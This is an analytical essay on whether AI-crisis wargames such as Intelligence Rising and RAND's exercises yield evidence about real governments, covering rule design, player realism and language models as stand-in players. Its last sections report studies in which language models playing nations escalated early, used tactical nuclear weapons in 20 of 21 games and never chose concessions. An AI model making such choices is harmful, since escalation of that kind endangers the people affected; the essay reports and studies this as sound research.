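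Researchers could address this better by varying realism than by only increasing it, since even a detailed exercise with real country names and former officials has no real voters. They could run the same AI crisis with fictional countries and with the United States and China, or with and without an election due in a month. If the effect of, say, a treaty inspection system survived all those changes, the case for expecting it outside the game would be much stronger. Reddie and Goldblum want similar tests of whether teams decide differently from individuals and whether other victory conditions would change the results. Schneider and colleagues call for work on immersion and expertise, although Reddie and Goldblum saw only negligible differences between games with more and fewer expert players.

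Such an experiment would take many runs. Suppose that inspections raised the share of games in which an AI agreement holds from 10% to 30%. Researchers would need about 120 runs, half with inspections and half without, to have a good chance of detecting the change. Intelligence Rising took almost four years to reach 43 runs, so at that pace the experiment would take more than ten years. Schneider and colleagues got 115 teams through their game in about two years, partly because teams had no opponent and nobody had to rule on their moves. Critics object to the absence of these features, but it allows many teams to play at once.

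There are still few experiments on AI crises. Schneider, Lamparth and Trinkunas, in *AI GONE AWRY Game, 2023-2024*, came closer to the real dispute by having players decide how to use a new AI tool in a crisis between the United States and China over Taiwan. The European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* urges governments and funders to pay for many more experimental games on AI and nuclear risk. Language models would be cheaper players than people. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame with AI players and two nuclear-armed countries in a border dispute, but they say nobody yet knows where AI escalation comes from.

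## Whether the rules of a game produce its results

The escalation that League and Dawson want to explain could come from their AI players or from their scenario, which begins with a fierce border dispute between two nuclear powers. The same doubt applies to games with human players, and it matters when other people cite the results. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that a race to superintelligence is self-defeating, partly because rivals might attack an American project. It supports this by citing Intelligence Rising, where teams in second place often attacked the leader. If they attacked because the rules gave a losing team nothing more to lose, the games add little support to that argument.

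A game's rules make some choices more attractive than others, but they seldom force a result, because players can still choose the less attractive ones. It therefore helps to know which choices each rule favors and roughly how strongly.

### What counts as winning

The introductory slides for Intelligence Rising describe win conditions that discourage cooperation. They list ways for one team to win and for everyone to lose, but no way for everyone to win, so a treaty that keeps the world peaceful for the whole game brings its signatories no reward. A team about to lose also risks little by attacking the leader, unless the attack wrecks global stability.

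In one run, this rule helped break a treaty. According to the players' accounts, the American team spent three turns, or six game years, negotiating a "Singapore Agreement" under which each government would stop its company from making AI more capable, and safety research would be public. Then China came close to winning on cyber power. To prevent that, the American team agreed to ignore Alphabet's research into cyber weapons that the treaty banned. Alphabet pursued AGI instead, China attacked its headquarters, and the United States responded with nuclear weapons. One American player concluded afterwards that a Chinese win would have been better than everyone losing, and wanted a version of the game that all teams could win together.

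Under the game's rules, the Americans would lose if China stayed three points ahead for a full turn. This threshold turned a worrying lead into an emergency, and the Americans gave up a treaty to deal with it. A real American government would also fear Chinese dominance in cyberspace, but it would not face final defeat under such a rule.

People also disagree about whether the two countries' real interests are as opposed as the rule implies. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the overall incentives favour international cooperation once the leading nations understand the risks of a race. A designer who agreed would add a shared victory to the rules and would probably see more treaties. Those treaties would be no better as evidence about the real incentives, because the designer would have chosen the game's incentives.

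Designers also include victory conditions for reasons unrelated to realism. In *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, a game designer considers leaving them out and concedes that this feels more scientific, but wants some kind of win so that people enjoy playing. *AGI development role-playing game* describes a game, modelled on Intelligence Rising, in which declaring a winner is optional. The issue also arises when the players are language models. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of simulated nuclear crises between such models, lists victory conditions among its deliberately artificial features.

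### Reliable parties, unreliable groups

Two other mechanics in Intelligence Rising, the separate safety rolls and the secret defection check, can make a group of fairly reliable teams look reckless or dishonest. One unsafe system ruins the ending for everyone, and one cheat breaks a treaty, so the same arithmetic applies to both. Suppose each system is safe, or each party complies, with a probability of 80%.

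| Systems or parties | All are safe, or all comply | At least one is unsafe, or defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 36% |
| 3 | 51% | 49% |
| 4 | 41% | 59% |

With three teams deploying, a good ending is little better than a coin toss, so the safety rule itself makes a shared finish dangerous.

The victory rule makes this worse. If a rival is about to deploy and a team holds back, the world has an 80% chance of survival, but the team cannot win by deploying. If the team deploys as well, and the facilitator counts both as winners, its chance of winning rises from zero to 64%, so the rules reward it for raising the risk of catastrophe from 20% to 36%. The rules also favour a joint project over a friendly race, because partners who build one system together roll only once.

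Rolling separate dice assumes that the systems fail for unrelated reasons. If American and Chinese companies used the same safety methods, their systems would tend to fail together. In the extreme case, where either all the systems are safe or none is, three deployments are no more dangerous than one, and the chance of a good ending stays at 80%. The truth is probably between these two extremes, and running the game more times cannot show where.

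If each of the four parties to a treaty independently complies 80% of the time, at least one of them will defect 59% of the time. For the treaty to survive 80% of the time, each party would have to comply about 95% of the time. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that defection was common in the few runs with an agreement on the most advanced AI, which is compatible with parties mostly keeping their word.

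The defectors were typically teams with a lot of AI talent, so most of the risk may come from the talent-rich party. If that party complies only 50% of the time and the other three comply 95% of the time, at least one of the four defects 57% of the time, almost the same as before. In that case, inspectors should concentrate on the talent-rich party. Researchers would need to count each party's decisions, not just broken treaties, to tell the two cases apart.

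The secret check may also encourage cheating, because the facilitator offers every party the option. A player who had not thought of cheating now has to decide whether to do it, and can answer in one word. A real government would have to come up with the plan itself, fund it, and hide it from inspectors and its own officials.

### The last turn

Suppose two countries sign an AI treaty that gives each 3 points for every turn in which both comply. If one cheats while the other complies, the cheater gets 5 points that turn and the other gets none. After that neither trusts the other, and each gets 1 point a turn, the same as if both cheat.

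If both countries know which turn is the last, each will cheat on it, because cheating earns 5 points rather than 3 and the other can't retaliate afterward. On the turn before, each can foresee that the treaty will collapse next turn whatever it does now, so both cheat then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so they cheat from the start and each gets 1 point a turn instead of the 3 it could have had. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

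People rarely reason back that far, but looking one turn ahead is enough to make a treaty fail near the end. The online nuclear game SIGNAL gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Among games with only large weapons that reached the last round without nuclear use, about 31% had nuclear use in that round, compared with an average of about 21% per earlier round. The rise is modest, and part of it may come from tensions that had been growing throughout the game.

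Now suppose the players don't know when the game will end, and after every turn there is a two-thirds chance of another. A country that keeps the treaty can expect 9 points in total, and one that cheats at once can expect 7, so keeping it is better as long as the other side does the same. If the chance of another turn is only one in three, cheating is better, by 5.5 points to 4.5. With these payoffs, the treaty can survive if the chance of another turn is at least one half.

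Players learn from the Intelligence Rising slides to expect four to six rounds, so they don't know exactly which will be the last, but they can guess from the time. Several of the worst events in the 43 runs came at the end, including rival deployments on the last turn, and some of them may have happened as much because the game was ending as because of the AI race. According to CSER, an early version ran until transformative AI appeared. That rule removes the time limit but makes deployment the final move, so the team that deploys never faces the other teams' response.

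### Little time and a duty to act

In Intelligence Rising, half an hour stands for two years, so each minute stands for about 24 days. When the American player in the Singapore run realised what Alphabet was doing, the team had about two minutes left to respond and had already used both of its actions. A real government would have had about seven weeks. Earlier in the run, the Chinese player had hurriedly reposted an amended draft of the treaty and left out a line in which China gave up a point of cyber power and promised not to hack. The American player signed without noticing the omission, which government lawyers would probably have caught.

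Compressed time therefore makes it harder to reach agreements that depend on detail, such as those on verification, and to repair an agreement once it begins to fail. It can also make agreements unrealistically easy to sign, since nobody has to persuade a legislature, an ally or a defence ministry. Games like this may produce both quick treaties and quick collapses too often.

Gruetzemacher told Axios that his team had tried hard to make a shorter version of the game, "and it just doesn't work". An abbreviated game still takes about three hours. If length affects how well the game works, it may also affect how the game ends, but the team has not published a comparison.

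The rules also require teams to keep acting. Teams may assign their AI researchers to safety but can't leave them idle, so a team that wants to pause must still give them work. Real governments often respond to a rival's move by waiting. Four teams taking two actions each for five turns produce 40 actions. If one action in 20 alarmed a rival enough to start a crisis, the chance of at least one crisis would be 87%. With one action per team per turn, it would be 64%, even though the players would be just as aggressive.

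The pressure to act in RAND's exercises comes from their format, because the group meets to choose among courses of action and advise the president. That action could as easily be a call to Beijing as a military alert.

### How fast the technology moves

Designers have to decide how quickly AI improves, and fast progress leaves fewer turns for building trust. The Singapore Agreement took three turns in a game that lasts four to six. The agreement had no arbiter and gave the governments no assurance of oversight. With twice as many turns between levels of technology, the same negotiators might have fixed both problems before AGI was close.

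Intelligence Rising and the exercise that Adler played both have fast progress built in, so in both the default pace works against slow diplomacy.

Fast AI progress in a game may also help cooperation. Avin and colleagues found that players reached agreements more easily when they could see a common threat, and faster progress lets them see it sooner. Fast progress may therefore give players more reason to negotiate but less time to do it. Only a comparison of games with different speeds could show which effect is larger.

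### Missing players and ready-made crises

The Endgame, a game D. Scott Phoenix tested in Berkeley, had about 40 players, with teams for AI companies, investors, the public and the AI. The only states were the United States and China, and they went to war early. Phoenix originally included the European Union but dropped it because its players had little to do. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* suggests that having just two states may presuppose conflict between them. With only two states, alliances can't shift, nobody can mediate, and anything that weakens one side looks like a gain for the other.

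The designers of Intelligence Rising also found that extra teams had few useful moves. Two independent groups of designers reached the same conclusion, which is some evidence that the smaller powers really do matter less. But the rules determine which moves are useful. In a game about building AI, a country that is good at inspecting data centres or brokering talks will have little to do unless the designer includes those moves and makes them count.

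More parties would not necessarily produce more cooperation. If each party complies 80% of the time, a treaty among four holds 41% of the time and a treaty among eight holds 17% of the time. A designer should test the effect of adding a mediator separately from the effect of adding four more parties that could cheat.

Companies that nobody plays can also affect a game's result. In the Singapore run, both governments and both companies agreed to restrain AI research, and the American players thought this would freeze the race. The facilitator then told them that companies outside the game, such as Sony and OpenAI, would carry on. This is realistic enough, but it meant that the players could not stop the race even if they all agreed to, and none of them could negotiate on behalf of the companies that continued it.

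Leaving out a rival can push players toward cooperation. In RAND's Robot Insurgency, where nobody could refuse on China's behalf and the briefing gave players a common enemy, all four groups called for cooperation. In RAND's Two Moonshots, which begins with a Chinese programme to reach AGI, players split between racing and seeking an understanding. The comparison is rough because different people played the two scenarios, but the difference is consistent with the premise largely shaping players' choices.

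The exercise for members of Congress left even less room for cooperation. Its premise made China the attacker before anyone had made a decision, as DiMolfetta reported in *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (2026).

### When the designer is also the referee

Intelligence Rising has written rules, but most of the decisions in it are open-ended policy actions, and the facilitator decides how the world reacts to them. In the Singapore run, the player for China had been considering only anonymous cyberattacks on Alphabet. That player reports that the facilitator, one of the game's designers, mentioned in a private call that other countries would condone military force. China then attacked with conventional weapons as well.

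Someone had to judge how other countries would react, and the judgement may have been sound. But a facilitator who expected worldwide outrage would probably have produced a different war or no war at all. If so, the evidence that AI races lead to military strikes is partly one designer's opinion about world politics.

This bias, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge, favours whatever the designer already believes. These designers worry about AI races, so the bias probably makes races look more dangerous. It may also make early, well-verified treaties look more effective, because the designers believe in those too.

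A facilitator has even more influence in a game with few rules. The Endgame put no limit on resources, so a team could release a new model or launch a cyberattack just by declaring it, and Phoenix decided what followed. When attacks use up no resources, players will probably attack more often. A budget for cyber operations would restrain them and leave less to the facilitator's discretion.

### Rules that copy the world

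Defenders of these games can reply that a rule may produce a result and still be realistic. If one unsafe AI anywhere could harm everyone, a game that left this out would mislead its players. Countries do sometimes cheat on treaties in secret. A real AI race could even have a last turn, because a country with a decisive lead might no longer fear retaliation, and promises made before that point would be hard to enforce. But governments would not know when that turn was coming, so a game that announces its last turn exaggerates the effect.

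This is a good defence of the rules, but a result that follows from a rule is only as credible as the rule. Someone who doubts that AI systems fail independently should doubt the danger of a shared finish as much after 43 runs as before the first. To settle that doubt, researchers would need to study how AI systems fail.

The games are better evidence of patterns that no rule required, such as the national blocs in Intelligence Rising. It is less clear what the teams' refusal to delay deployment shows, because the victory conditions and the late hour both encouraged it. But those conditions cannot be the whole explanation, since players also went ahead with risky AI in the earlier version, which Avin and colleagues tested at more than 30 events. In the Singapore run, once China had defeated its rivals, it chose to spend years checking its system before deploying it fully. This is only one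 case, but it suggests that other teams refused to wait more from fear of a rival than from impatience.

Behaviour that runs against a game's incentives deserves more weight than behaviour that follows them. The American team in the Singapore run worked for three turns on a treaty that earned it no points, and one of its players said the motive was simply a liking for cooperation. Players in Robot Insurgency still wanted ways to deter China after the briefing had given them strong reasons to work with it. Their wariness is more informative than their call for cooperation, which the scenario encouraged.

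### Separating the rules from the players

The most direct test is to change one rule and leave the rest alone.

| Design choice | Usual push | A change that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Teams win separately | Against cooperation | Add a victory that all teams share |
| Known last turn | Against cooperation, mostly near the end | Roll a die after each turn to decide whether play continues |
| Every team must act | Towards crises | Let teams pass and leave researchers idle |
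| Years squeezed into minutes | Against repairing agreements | Stop the clock during negotiations |
| Fast AI progress | Against slow diplomacy, though it may cause alarm sooner | Double the number of turns between levels of technology |
| Only two states | Mostly towards conflict | Add a state that can mediate or inspect |
| Crisis chosen beforehand | Towards the response the crisis calls for | Give groups different briefings at random |
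| Designer decides outcomes | Towards the designer's beliefs | Have a sceptic decide them |

About 45 runs with a treaty, split evenly between games with and without a shared victory, would probably be enough to detect a large effect, such as a fall in the share of treaties broken from 60% to 20%. But players in Intelligence Rising seldom agreed to restrain the most advanced AI, so researchers would have to start each run with a treaty already signed. To test an uncertain ending, they would also have to book the room for longer than they need, so that players can't work out the last turn from the schedule.

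Changing the designer is harder, because anyone who writes a new game changes many rules at once. It would be easier to keep the rules and change the referee. Organisers could take contested moves from past runs, such as an export ban or a strike on a company's headquarters, and ask several specialists with different views of China to rule on each one separately. Wide disagreement would mean that the endings depended heavily on the referee. The Intelligence Rising team could also use its existing records to check whether wars and treaties were more common under some facilitators than others. It could compare the 33 of 43 runs that had a single facilitator, although about 11 runs per facilitator would reveal only large differences.

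Both tests would be easier if organisers published their rules in full. The Intelligence Rising team made its introductory slides public but, when readers asked for the rest, said that many of the rules were still in development and known only to the developers. With complete rules, outsiders could have a computer play the mechanical parts thousands of times with random moves. Suppose 60% of those random games ended in catastrophe. If 65% of 40 games with human players also ended that way, the rules alone could explain nearly all of those catastrophes. If only 20% did, the players would be avoiding an outcome that the rules made likely, and researchers would need to explain why.

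## Whether players act as national leaders would

A game in which players avoid a catastrophe that the rules made likely is reassuring about governments only if national leaders would do the same. Organisers can look for players who resemble leaders, but even a former president playing a game doesn't have to persuade a real Senate or put real cities at risk.

### What a leader has and a player lacks

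In *Article Review 157*, Tecott (2022) assesses Lin-Greenberg and colleagues' case for wargames as a research method. Tecott accepts that designers can confront players with the results of their choices, but doubts that this is enough to make players think like a policymaker whose decision could kill millions.

Players risk nothing worse than embarrassment if a rival betrays them, so they should sign agreements more readily than national leaders would. They also risk little by attacking. This second effect probably matters more once a crisis has begun, because war is what real leaders have most reason to fear. A game may therefore make cooperation in a crisis look harder than it would be in reality.

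Players who remember a real catastrophe can feel some of the dread that a game lacks. According to *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, many of the people at RAND in the 1950s had fled or lived through the Second World War, and few were cavalier about nuclear war. Players in AI wargames have no memory of an AI catastrophe to draw on.

Leaders also have opponents at home. An American president needs two-thirds of the Senate to ratify a treaty, and a Chinese leader has to keep the support of the party and the army. Wargames that leave out such opponents should make cooperation look easier than it is.

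Leaders' beliefs about the public also matter, even when those beliefs are wrong. Kertzer, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy*, compared seven pairs of surveys from 2004 to 2024, of 4,852 foreign policy elites and 13,687 members of the American public. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. A president who makes that mistake might turn down an AI agreement that voters would have accepted. Officials would probably make the same mistake in a game, which would make the game a more accurate picture of how leaders behave. A designer who modelled voters from opinion polls would lose that accuracy.

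Secret intelligence can show whether a rival is keeping an agreement, which makes signing one less risky. Players who lack it should find cooperation harder than leaders do. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think that anyone who sees only public information about AI development probably has a limited or mistaken picture of it. Most players are in that position. Some organisers instead tell players more than leaders would know, which makes cooperation look easier. RAND did this in Robot Insurgency when it told players who had carried out the attack.

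In most games an order takes effect as soon as a player gives it. A real president who agreed to pause AI development would depend on agencies, contractors and laboratories to obey, and some of them might delay or hide a project. Leaving this out makes cooperation look easier than it would be. Intelligence Rising includes part of the problem by making the companies separate teams, and the American companies often do deceive their government, but no government team has to worry about its own army or intelligence service.

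Disobedience and independent judgement can also prevent a war. Gruetzemacher and colleagues mention Vasili Arkhipov and Stanislav Petrov, Soviet officers whose decisions probably averted nuclear conflict in 1962 and 1983. A game in which everyone follows orders leaves out such people, so it may look more dangerous than reality.

Finally, players have only hours to build trust, while leaders can take years, which should make cooperation look harder than it really is. But many players already trust one another when they arrive. Existing groups arranged 38 of the 43 Intelligence Rising runs, so the people playing China and the United States were often colleagues or classmates. In the other five runs, held at conferences, players did not know one another beforehand. If agreements held more often in the 38 runs, friendships from outside the game could be one reason, although five runs are too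 few for a good comparison.

No single correction accounts for the differences between players and national leaders, because they distort results in opposite directions. Players don't have to work through legislatures and bureaucracies, so the treaties they sign quickly are weaker evidence that states would reach agreement. Players also don't feel the dread that leaders would, and they have hours rather than years to negotiate, so talks that collapse in the last half-hour of a game are weaker evidence that real talks would fail.

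### Who plays

The players in Intelligence Rising probably understood AI better than most heads of government do. In at least 10 of the 43 runs, more than half of them worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training for such work. Players from technical jobs concentrated on capabilities and research breakthroughs, while those from policy or business paid more attention to institutions and markets.

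Later players also arrived knowing more about AI risk, and the facilitators noticed that this pushed runs towards the harder problems of racing and coordination. A change in results between 2020 and 2024 could therefore come from the players rather than from changes in the world.

RAND recruits players closer to government, though only 17 of the 50 in Robot Insurgency were current or former officials. Anderson (2022), in *The Value of Nuclear Crisis Simulations*, writes that senior civilian leaders seldom take part even in the US Defense Department's own wargames, and that a colonel or someone more junior often plays them. The officials who take part in wargames usually work for the decision-makers.

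### Officials who would not use nuclear weapons

The best evidence on senior players comes from the Cold War. *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (Pauly 2018) examines why no country has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945. It draws on the records of 26 American political-military games from 1958 to 1972, in which senior political and military leaders faced opponents with and without nuclear weapons. Afterwards, the players discussed at length why they had acted as they did.

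Players were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, and Pauly counted the reasons they gave. Ludvik's *Article Review 120* (2019) reports the totals. Some games are counted under more than one reason because their players gave several.

| Reason for restraint | Games in which players gave it, out of 26 |
|---|---|
| Deterrence: the enemy might retaliate or the war might escalate | 12 |
| Practicality: nuclear weapons would not help militarily | 9 |
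| Reputation | 8 |
| Ethics | 3 |
| Precedent | 1 |

How impressive this restraint is depends on the scenario. Pauly's appendix describes one game, POLEX I, only as a "Poland crisis". Ludvik thinks that if the Soviet Union was merely suppressing an ally, as it did in Hungary in 1956, an American decision not to start a nuclear war over it would not be puzzling. He also thinks that about a quarter of Pauly's classifications of the players' reasons are debatable.

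A game called DETEX is more persuasive because its design cannot explain the players' caution. Its designers tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as they could, yet the players could not see how nuclear bombing would deter further attacks. In EPSILON 72, players could not get anyone to assure them that a conflict would stay limited after a nuclear strike. One record includes the comment "We waltzed around this question."

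These players had no real cities to lose either, so imagined consequences were evidently enough to restrain them. They may also have been protecting their reputations. An official who recommends a nuclear strike in front of colleagues and superiors could look reckless long after the game ends, and that would make officials more cautious in a game than in private.

At least one player found crisis games realistic. John McNaughton, a Pentagon official, had played in Thomas Schelling's games a few months before the Cuban missile crisis. During the crisis he remarked that "this crisis sure demonstrates how realistic Schelling's games are". He was well placed to compare the two, but one man's impression is not enough to show that the games reproduced the likely outcome of a crisis as well as its confusion and arguments.

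Pauly also found that the officials were much more cautious than undergraduates who played similar games at Stanford in the 1960s. If that difference holds for AI crises, games with young players exaggerate how readily a losing state would attack. But the officials and the undergraduates played in separate sets of games, which may have differed in more than their players.

In the International Crisis Wargame, hundreds of people with different backgrounds played the same scenarios. In the second crisis, 6 of the 48 teams with a nuclear expert used nuclear weapons, compared with 3 of the 49 without one. Teams with an average age in the twenties used them in 1 case out of 13, and teams averaging 50 or over in 1 out of 15. Neither comparison supports the idea that expertise or age brings restraint, though a difference of three teams is too small to show that experts made teams less restrained.

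The results by location fit Pauly's pattern better. None of the 15 teams at the US Naval War College used nuclear weapons, while 3 of the 15 at Stanford did. But if those three were distributed at random among the 30 teams, all three would be at Stanford about one time in nine. More teams also had the cyber weapon at Stanford than at the Naval War College, and no team without it used nuclear weapons.

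A newer experiment, *Human vs. Machine*, had 107 national security experts play a fictional US-China crisis, but it compared them with language models, not with students or the public.

Pauly's reasons for restraint apply to some AI decisions more than others. Fear of retaliation should make leaders hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data centres. It should restrain them less from a cyberattack they think they can deny, and players in Intelligence Rising seemed to feel that cyber operations broke fewer norms than military force. It gives leaders even less reason to delay deploying an unsafe AI, since the danger comes from their own country's system. So officials might attack less often than players in Intelligence Rising did, but be no slower to deploy unsafe AI.

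### How far officials differ from other people

In a 2022 article, *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, Joshua Kertzer collected 26 studies in which researchers had run the same experiment on ordinary people and on political elites, such as politicians, civil servants and military officers. For each effect studied, he tested whether the experimental change had moved the two groups by different amounts. After correcting for the number of tests, he found a significant difference for only 19 of the 162 effects, or about 12%.

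Two groups will respond alike if an experiment affects neither of them, so similar responses from elites and the public don't by themselves show that ordinary players can stand in for leaders. Guntermann and Lenz (2022) checked for this in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. They removed 23 effects that were placebos, non-political or otherwise unsuitable, combined similar ones, and then looked separately at the experimental changes that had clearly affected at least one group.

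| Effects compared | Number | Elites and public differed significantly |
|---|---|---|
| Kertzer's full set | 162 | 12% |
| After removing unsuitable effects and combining similar ones | 90 | 23% |
| Only those that moved the public | 28 | 43% |
| Only those that moved elites | 30 | 63% |

The last two rows probably overstate the gap, because selecting effects that were significant among elites favors those exaggerated by chance in a small sample, and exaggerated effects tend to look different from the public's. The top row probably understates the gap, because many of the studies were too small to detect a difference. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has only an 11% chance of detecting the effect it was designed to find. They conclude that Kertzer's calculation holds up under their checks, but that researchers need more experiments that change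 people's answers before they can say with confidence that elites and the public respond alike.

Kertzer's evidence on opinions is stronger. He compared how 5,741 foreign policy elites and 20,479 members of the American public answered 1,504 questions between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between their answers ranged from 0.38 in 2016 to 0.80 in 1986, where 1 would be a perfect match in pattern. After he adjusted for demographic differences, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the gap therefore comes from who becomes part of the elite, and less from holding office. Guntermann and Lenz found a similarly high correlation, 0.87, in the experiments' control conditions.

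That suggests organisers could easily improve their games by recruiting players with roughly the age and education of a cabinet. These players might still be more or less cautious than real leaders, because the correlation between elite and public answers would be perfect even if elites were 20 percentage points less willing to use force on every question.

Pauly and Kertzer can both be right, because Pauly looked mainly at how cautious people are and Kertzer at how much a change in circumstances affects their choices. Suppose, with invented numbers, that students attack a rival in 40% of runs without an inspection treaty and in 20% with one, while officials attack in 25% and 5%. A researcher who tested only students would overstate how often officials attack but would correctly find that the treaty reduces attacks by 20 percentage points. Experimental wargamers who recruit students hope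 that the two groups will respond to changes alike, but the bottom half of the table above is a reason not to assume they will.

### A careful, predictable China

Every result about cooperation between the United States and China depends on how the players portrayed China. In Intelligence Rising, the Chinese government was typically more responsible and predictable than the American one. Its players put AI talent into safety research, or had Tencent do so, and approached American companies about safety. When China won the race, its players had often reduced the risk of an unsafe system as far as they could. The careless actors were usually the companies rather than either government.

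The game's rules partly explain why the China team looks steadier. Elections can upset the American team's plans, while China has no elections in the game and can pursue one policy throughout, whoever is playing it. The real Chinese government can also reverse course, as it did when it dropped its zero-Covid policy in December 2022.

The players' own outlook may explain more of how they play. Mirror-imaging is the mistake of assuming that a rival reasons as you do. A British researcher who fears that advanced AI could kill everyone may have China do what the researcher thinks any sensible government would, such as fund safety research and call Washington. An American officer who sees world politics mainly as a contest for power might make the same mistake and play China as aggressive.

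The direction of the bias from mirror-imaging depends on who is playing. In games full of people who worry about AI, it should make China look more willing to cooperate than it may be. It can also make the two teams understand each other better than the real governments would. If both teams come from the same London study group, the team playing China may accept that an American export ban is a safety measure, while officials in Beijing might see it as an attempt to keep their country weak.

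Mirror-imaging cannot fully explain how players acted, because the same sort of people played the companies and made them careless. Players must also have relied on ideas about how companies, Washington and Beijing behave, and those ideas vary between exercises. Chinese leaders who were competent and worried about AI were fairly normal in Intelligence Rising, but the AI Futures Project treated a game with such leaders as a special variant.

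Gruetzemacher and colleagues are right to doubt that players who are confident in a role play it accurately. If Americans struggle to play a president from the other party, despite hearing about such presidents all their lives, European players have little basis for claiming to know how the Chinese leadership would answer an offer.

If China's real leaders would be less careful about safety than the players were, the facilitators have less reason for their growing acceptance of a Chinese victory. The finding about late talks is less affected. Those talks usually failed even when the players had China take safety seriously, and it is hard to see why a more reckless China would have made them succeed.

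Tecott lists the portrayal of adversaries among the problems researchers still need to work on. Chinese officials or scholars would bring knowledge that Western players lack, but they might feel obliged to act out their government's public position in front of foreigners. Western specialists on China could speak more freely, though they disagree with one another.

Organisers could use that disagreement by giving the same American proposal to ten China teams with different backgrounds and comparing their replies. If nine accepted, the result would not depend much on who played China, but if five accepted, organisers could learn very little from a single run with one China team. They could also have the same people play the United States in one run and China in another. Players who made nearly the same choices for nearly the same reasons in both roles would probably be acting as themselves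 rather than as national leaders.

### What officials bring

Defenders of using officials as players argue that officials know things no other method captures. An official may know which department will object to a plan, what the lawyers will refuse to sign and which arguments tend to win in meetings. Much of this is secret or unwritten, so a survey designer would not know to ask about it.

Pauly, who studied old wargames, claims they simulated "how leaders and advisers would debate the use of nuclear weapons in crisis". Records of real nuclear deliberations often stay classified, but in the wargame files censors mostly redact weapons capabilities and leave the discussion readable. Some players had also faced real nuclear crises. Ludvik points out that McGeorge Bundy, national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, took part in both the games and actual crises where nuclear use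 was possible.

Advisers in a game can show which options would reach the president and what people would say against each, but not what the president would decide, because a president may ignore all their advice. Advisers' knowledge also goes out of date. A former official knows how an earlier administration worked, but a crisis over AI might depend on company executives who had no part in the crises that official remembers.

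Officials know their own governments best, so the players in RAND's European exercises could show how their ministries might respond to a crisis. But a senior official in Berlin or Paris would not necessarily know how quickly Beijing would reply to an offer.

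## Whether language models can stand in for human players

Senior officials are hard to recruit, and nobody can play the same crisis twice without remembering how it went. A language model can start the same scenario hundreds of times with no memory of earlier attempts. League and Dawson, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, estimate that AI players can complete hundreds of runs in hours, while people would complete dozens over months. At that speed, the experiment on treaty inspections that would take the Intelligence Rising team more than ten years could be finished in a day.

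With models, the organiser also controls what each player knows. A researcher can delete one sentence from a model's briefing and see whether the decision changes, whereas a retired admiral brings decades of opinions. Models will also write out reasons for every move, although those reasons may not be what produced it. These features make models attractive for running wargames as experiments, but the results are useful as evidence about states only if models choose as leaders would, or at least react to a change in the situation as leaders would.

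### The same crisis, played by experts and by models

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4, run countries that could trade, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, while another model described the consequences. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated early on, and some of the escalation was sudden and hard to predict. The study had no human players for comparison, so it could not show whether officials would have escalated less.

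*Human vs. Machine*, by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compares human experts with language models in the same wargame. The scenario places an American carrier group near the Taiwan Strait, facing many small Chinese militia boats. In the human games, 107 experts formed 21 teams, which advised the president on when to open fire and whether to use a new AI-enabled weapon. Whatever a team advised, in the second move the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the team recommends a response. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both long out of date, simulated whole teams, playing 80 games for each version of the instructions.

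Teams could choose from 21 actions over the two moves. GPT-3.5 chose 13 of them about as often as the experts did, but GPT-4 did so for only 8. These matches are weak evidence of agreement because there were only 21 human teams. If half the human teams and 70% of the simulated teams chose an action, a comparison of this size would miss the difference more often than not.

The models were more likely than the experts to hand decisions to the AI weapon. GPT-4 tended to let it pick targets, and GPT-3.5 let it fire on its own. Yet the models were not simply more warlike. Both favoured holding fire unless fired upon, and in the second move they leaned towards offering China economic incentives as well as raising weapons production.

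Adding the president's priorities to the briefing made GPT-3.5 fire on Chinese vessels 17 percentage points more often, even though these priorities included avoiding escalation with China. That goal ranked third, and protecting American service members ranked first.

Lamparth and colleagues also randomly varied three features of the scenario to see whether the changes affected models and human experts in the same way. The crew's training had no detectable effect on either group, while China's posture changed the choices of both. The weapon's accuracy affected the models' choices, but there was only a hint of an effect on the experts, and 21 teams were too few to confirm it. This is the most encouraging result for using models as substitutes for human players, though it covers only three changes in one scenario.

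The simulated discussions were much less convincing. Players stated an option, gave arguments for and against it, and agreed with one another, in what the researchers call a "farcical harmony". Telling them to disagree more did not help. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or as an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to the team's decisions. A forecaster who is unsure whether China's leaders are cautious or belligerent therefore can't use these simulations to see how much the difference would matter.

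### Nuclear use in 20 games out of 21

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had newer models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) lead two fictional powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in all. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move and announced an intention. Each side then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced, from 30 options ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

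At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for military targets, in 95% of the games. In 76%, one side or both at least threatened a strategic strike. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. A model chose it once, and the other two resulted from a rule that simulates accidents by sometimes replacing a nuclear move with a more extreme one. Eight of the 30 options were concessions, and no model chose one, even when it was losing.

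This is almost the opposite of the restraint Pauly found among American officials in Cold War games, but the rules of Payne's game favour escalation. The side that takes the more escalatory action gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two sides' actions, and a large enough lead wins outright. Threats against enemy cities carry much less weight until someone has used a nuclear weapon, which gives players a reason to use one. According to one briefing, the side that strikes first will probably survive, while the side that hesitates faces annihilation.

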